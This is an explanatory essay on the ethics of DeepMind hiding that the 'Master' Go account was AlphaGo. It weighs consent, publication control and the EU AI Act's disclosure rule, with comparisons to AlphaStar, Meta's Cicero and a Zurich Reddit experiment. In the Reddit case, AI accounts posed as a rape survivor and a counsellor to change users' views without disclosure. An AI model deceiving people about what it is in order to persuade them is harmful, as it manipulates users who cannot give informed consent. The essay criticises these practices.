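DeepMind hid from the professionals that they were playing a program and that the program was AlphaGo. Most of the Go world worked out within days that Master was a program. Outsiders could only guess that it was AlphaGo until 4 January, although Ke Jie said afterwards that he had known all along. The secrecy did little harm and drew few complaints, but DeepMind could have told its opponents that they faced a program without naming itself.

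### A machine, but whose?

Master's results and stamina revealed that it was a program. It played about ten games a day with hardly a break, "barely pausing to think", as the Wall Street Journal put it in a passage reprinted by HPCwire. On the evening of 30 December, with the record at 20–0, Ali Jabarin wrote on Facebook that he didn't know whether it was AlphaGo but that it was "definitely some strong computer". A member of Life in 19x19 copied his post to the forum. By 4 January, Dou was calling this view essentially universal.

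Kotaku Australia, a games site, noted two details that seemed to suggest that Master was a person, though neither was good evidence. Jabarin had received a polite message declining a match, but a human operator could have typed it. Someone had also offered a reward for beating the account, but the offer came from Gu Li.

It was much harder to tell who had built the program. Scientific American reported that Chinese and South Korean scientists had said they were working on strong Go programs. On Life in 19x19, pookpooi listed the candidates, including DeepZenGo from Japan, Xing Tian, Tencent's Jueyi and GodMoves, which was rumoured to be linked to the computer maker Acer. Master's account was registered as South Korean, so pookpooi also considered Dolbaram, the only South Korean program that came to mind.

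The Taipei Times (2017), citing the Chinese site The Observer, said the account was apparently registered as Korean in homage to AlphaGo's honorary 9 dan from South Korea. This was a guess, and the newspaper dated the award to January 2016, two months too early. The Korean registration misled at least one person who was trying to identify the program, which belonged to a London company.

Kotaku Australia doubted that Google was responsible, because the company had publicised the Lee Sedol match heavily and seemed unlikely to release such a strong program without announcing it. Other clues suggested that it was Google. On FoxGo, Master had a crown beside its name, unlike Xing Tian. Ke Jie said that Master was much better than Xing Tian, which he placed at about the level of AlphaGo Lee. The Next Web's *Google secretly squared off its AI against leading Go players* (2017) traces the AlphaGo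 rumour to a Chinese newspaper, Western China Metropolis Daily. Aja Huang neither confirmed nor denied the theory when people put it to him, replying "interesting".

Yamato, the developer of the Japanese program Zen, had a better reason for suspecting AlphaGo. In Tayek's thread *it's alphago* (2017), on a mailing list for Go programmers, Yamato wrote that Master's identity had been almost clear because such a program was so hard to build. Yamato thought that within a year another team could match the version that beat Fan Hui, but that matching AlphaGo Lee would be very hard and matching anything later nearly impossible. Yamato had been frustrated that so many people disagreed, and was relieved when DeepMind confirmed that Master was AlphaGo.

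The doubters had some excuse, because an earlier rumour had misled people. In February 2016, the Korean news channel YTN reported that a Tygem account called "deepmind" might be AlphaGo. CutFirstThinkLater wrote in *AlphaGo seems to be on Tygem... and it seems quite strong* that a professional who also worked on AI saw a machine's judgement in the account's moves. YTN also reported that one opponent had chosen a strange opening because he suspected a robot, but another forum member pointed out that this player often opened that way. Huang said he was playing on the account himself. Some members didn't believe him, because the account had beaten professionals and he was an amateur, though a strong one. The account had won only 11 of its 20 most recent games, and one member later recalled that the reports had made professionals more confident in Lee Sedol.

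### The name DeepMind had said it would use

Huang had also written publicly that the team had not yet decided to play online, but that if it did, AlphaGo's account would be called AlphaGo(P) on the Tygem server and AlphaGoBot on another server, KGS. A forum member quoted him in *AlphaGo playing on Tygem or a silly rumor* (2016), a thread started by another member, Brady.

The member took the quotation second-hand from Reddit, where someone had copied it from the programmers' mailing list with a link to the original. But the thread dates from May 2016, seven months before Master's first game, so nobody invented the quotation after the games to embarrass DeepMind.

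The statement helped to hide Master. Kotaku Australia doubted that Google was behind the account partly because Google already had two accounts reserved on the big Go servers. People who remembered Huang's plan therefore had a reason to suspect someone else.

In spring 2017, a forum member called hydrogenpi7 complained in the thread *Exploring the Frontiers of Knowledge (Demis Hassabis)* that Google had not kept its word and that "Master deceived us once". Before the announcement, another member had joked in Huang's defence that if the new program's name was Master, Huang had told the truth about AlphaGo.

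Huang had described a plan that could change, but he had made a definite statement to people who cared about the answer. DeepMind then did the opposite without correcting the statement. It could have done so without identifying Master by announcing in the autumn that the team might also test under other names.

### What Ke Jie and the servers knew

After the chat message on 4 January, Ke Jie described himself on Weibo as "someone who knew its identity from the beginning", in a forum member's translation. Quartz also reported that he had known before Google confirmed Master's identity, and the Wall Street Journal reported that he had been quietly briefed in advance.

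His other remarks fit this. He said he had spent a week preparing his last move, and a week before 4 January was 28 December, the day before the first game. But "a week" may be a round number, and he did not say who had told him. If he did know from the start, he seems not to have told Jabarin, who talked to him on 30 December and still could not say whether the program was AlphaGo. Ke's comparison with Xing Tian, which forum members used as a clue, would also have come from someone who already knew.

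It is less clear what the companies that ran the servers knew, because neither is on record about it. Some indirect evidence suggests that Tygem helped. CutFirstThinkLater wrote that a new account had to win its way up from 3 dan to 9 dan. Yet Magister's first known game was against a professional, and the account had the "(P)" that Tygem put after professionals' names. The simplest explanation is that Tygem's staff set up the account that way, but they could have done so without knowing that it belonged to DeepMind. Gu Li, one of the opponents, was also a co-founder of FoxGo, but that doesn't prove he knew.

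The rules for the "(P)" are also uncertain. AlphaGo had some claim to it, since the professional players' body in South Korea had awarded it an honorary 9 dan, according to ITPro's *AlphaGo achieves near-divine status*. Huang's plan to call the account AlphaGo(P) suggests that he expected Tygem to agree. FoxGo evidently tolerated programs, since Xing Tian played there. So the account may have broken no rule, but a player who saw "Master(P)" would naturally expect a human professional.

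The "(P)" mark also helped because a newcomer with no record needed some way to show that it was worth playing. A member explained in CutFirstThinkLater's thread that strong professionals on Tygem constantly turned down players they thought too weak. Master itself accepted games only from professionals, according to 9to5Google.

### The case for anonymity

Hassabis said the games were meant to check whether the new version worked as well as DeepMind hoped, but his statement did not explain why they had to be anonymous. A reader of Kotaku Australia (2017) suggested that Google wanted either to avoid a flood of challengers or to see whether people would recognise an AI. The first reason is weak, because DeepMind could have declined challenges under any name.

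A better argument for secrecy is that people play differently against a famous machine. They may be nervous, or try tricks they would never use against a person. If DeepMind wanted to see how Master did against ordinary professional play, it had a reason to hide that Master was AlphaGo. Nobody seems to have made this argument publicly at the time.

This probably worked in the first games. It no longer worked by the last day, since Zhou Junxun mirrored Master's moves and Ke Jie had prepared something special. Ordinary play is also not always the best test. Darren Cook, a software developer, wrote in Tayek's thread that the Lee Sedol games had never seemed to probe AlphaGo's possible weaknesses, such as complicated whole-board fights. Professionals who know they are playing a program have more reason to look for such weaknesses, so an open test might have taught DeepMind more.

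DeepMind also changed how AlphaGo picked its moves. At a talk in Cambridge in March 2017, the forum member Uberdude asked Hassabis why Master's openings were so unconventional. By Uberdude's account, Hassabis said the team had adjusted a setting called "heat", so that the program might choose its fifth-best move if that was only slightly worse. Another member explained that the program usually chooses a move with score s with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where T is the heat. If two moves' scores differ by 0.01 and T is also 0.01, the program picks the worse move about 37% as often as the better one. If T is 0.001, it almost never picks the worse move.

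The change would have made AlphaGo harder to recognise from its earlier games, though Hassabis did not give that as the purpose. It also matters to anyone studying the openings, because some of Master's moves may not have been the ones it rated highest. Players had been copying those moves for more than two months by then.

Others welcomed the games themselves. AlphaGo had played only about a dozen in public before, and Niall Cardin, a British player, told Nature it was "fantastic" to have so many more to study. That is a good reason to play in public, but the games would have been just as useful under AlphaGo's name.

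The stakes were also low, since these were quick, unofficial games. Professionals routinely use screen names on Go servers. Park Junghwan, for example, played against Master under the name "XIUZHI". But opponents could not expect an account marked as a professional's to belong to a program.

### The case against it

Few people objected at the time. Hydrogenpi7, a spectator, objected months later. Kotaku Australia described the Go community as more excited than dismayed, and the opponents quoted in the press were upset by Master's strength rather than its secrecy. Most of the following objections are therefore analysis rather than complaints the players are known to have made.

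Consent is a bigger problem for the early games than for the later ones. The nine players who lost on 29 December had almost no way of knowing what they faced, because there was no winning streak yet and no rumour. Jabarin's post on 30 December changed that, and 28 of Master's 44 opponents played their first game after it. Kang Dongyun and Shi Yue first challenged Master on 3 January, when nearly everyone thought it was a program, and Bambusch writes that top professionals "eagerly played" it. Many of them probably wanted to play it because it was a machine.

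Even so, professionals willing to play an unknown program were not necessarily willing to test a product for Google. A professional who knew might have asked for more time per move, a chance to prepare or a fee. Google had offered a $1 million prize in the Lee Sedol match, while Master's opponents provided 60 test games without pay. They might well have agreed anyway, but only Ke Jie seems to have known enough to decide.

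The defeats were public, and thousands of people watched some of the games. Professionals accept the risk of losing in public whenever they play on a server under a name their fans recognise. But Master's opponents did not know that newspapers around the world would soon report their losses as defeats by Google's AI. This harmed them, though the harm was small for players who kept coming back, as Park did four times.

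A more serious objection is that anonymity let DeepMind decide whether the public would ever hear about the test. If Master had lost ten games, the company could have closed the account and said nothing, and few people could have connected the games to AlphaGo. The 60–0 record isn't in doubt, since anyone can check it, but outsiders could learn how far AlphaGo had come only when DeepMind chose to tell them. Yamato pointed out that the company had published none of its improvements since its first Nature paper.

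DeepMind could have avoided most of these problems by labelling the account as a program without naming the owner. The professionals would have known what they were playing, and DeepMind could still have announced its result when it liked. It would have lost the chance to play unsuspecting opponents, but that lasted only a day or two. DeepMind would also have had to announce the test in advance to prevent selective reporting.

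### AlphaStar, Cicero and the Reddit experiment

DeepMind asked for consent in its next big test of this kind. In July 2019, Blizzard, the publisher of the strategy game StarCraft II, announced that DeepMind's program AlphaStar would play anonymously on its European servers. AlphaStar would face only players who had opted in, and they would not know which of their games were against it. This approach keeps play natural and gives people a choice. It would have been harder to use with Master, because there are so few top Go professionals that asking them all would have effectively announced the test.

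Unlike AlphaGo, Meta's program Cicero had to talk to its opponents. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances in private and often break them. In 2022, Cicero anonymously played 40 games in an online league with 82 human players. The website told its users that it took part in AI research, but the players learned only afterwards that Cicero had been in their games. Hiding the machine affects the game itself in Diplomacy, because players have to decide whether to trust the person writing to them, whereas a Go move is equally good whoever makes it.

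In a University of Zurich experiment from late 2024 to early 2025, researchers used AI accounts to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their opinions. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some under invented identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and after an outcry the researchers decided not to publish their results. Master's opponents had at least agreed to a contest with a stranger who was trying to beat them, whereas the Reddit users thought they were hearing about other people's lives when they read comments meant to change their beliefs.

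### Would Article 50 cover an account like Master?

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with AI no later than their first interaction. The rule doesn't apply where this is obvious to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Under the Act's timetable, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying several other parts of the Act, but not this one.

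Even if the Act had existed then, it would not have applied to Master's games, because the servers and nearly all the opponents were in Asia. It is less clear whether the Act would apply to a similar account on a European server today. Its wording is not limited to conversation, so playing a game could count as interaction. DeepMind might argue that the interaction was not direct because a human operator entered the moves, but that defence seems weak when the operator only copies the program's choices.

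The exception for obvious cases would not help much either. Master's first opponents had no reason to suspect a program. Today, an unknown player who beat every professional would look suspicious at once, but many people would assume a human was cheating with KataGo.

DeepMind's best argument would be that Master was research. The Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, which might protect a prototype like Master, since DeepMind never sold AlphaGo. The Act also exempts testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, which could describe games against unsuspecting people on a public server. A commercial Go site in the EU that gave its own programs human-sounding names and let customers believe they were playing people could not argue that it was doing research.
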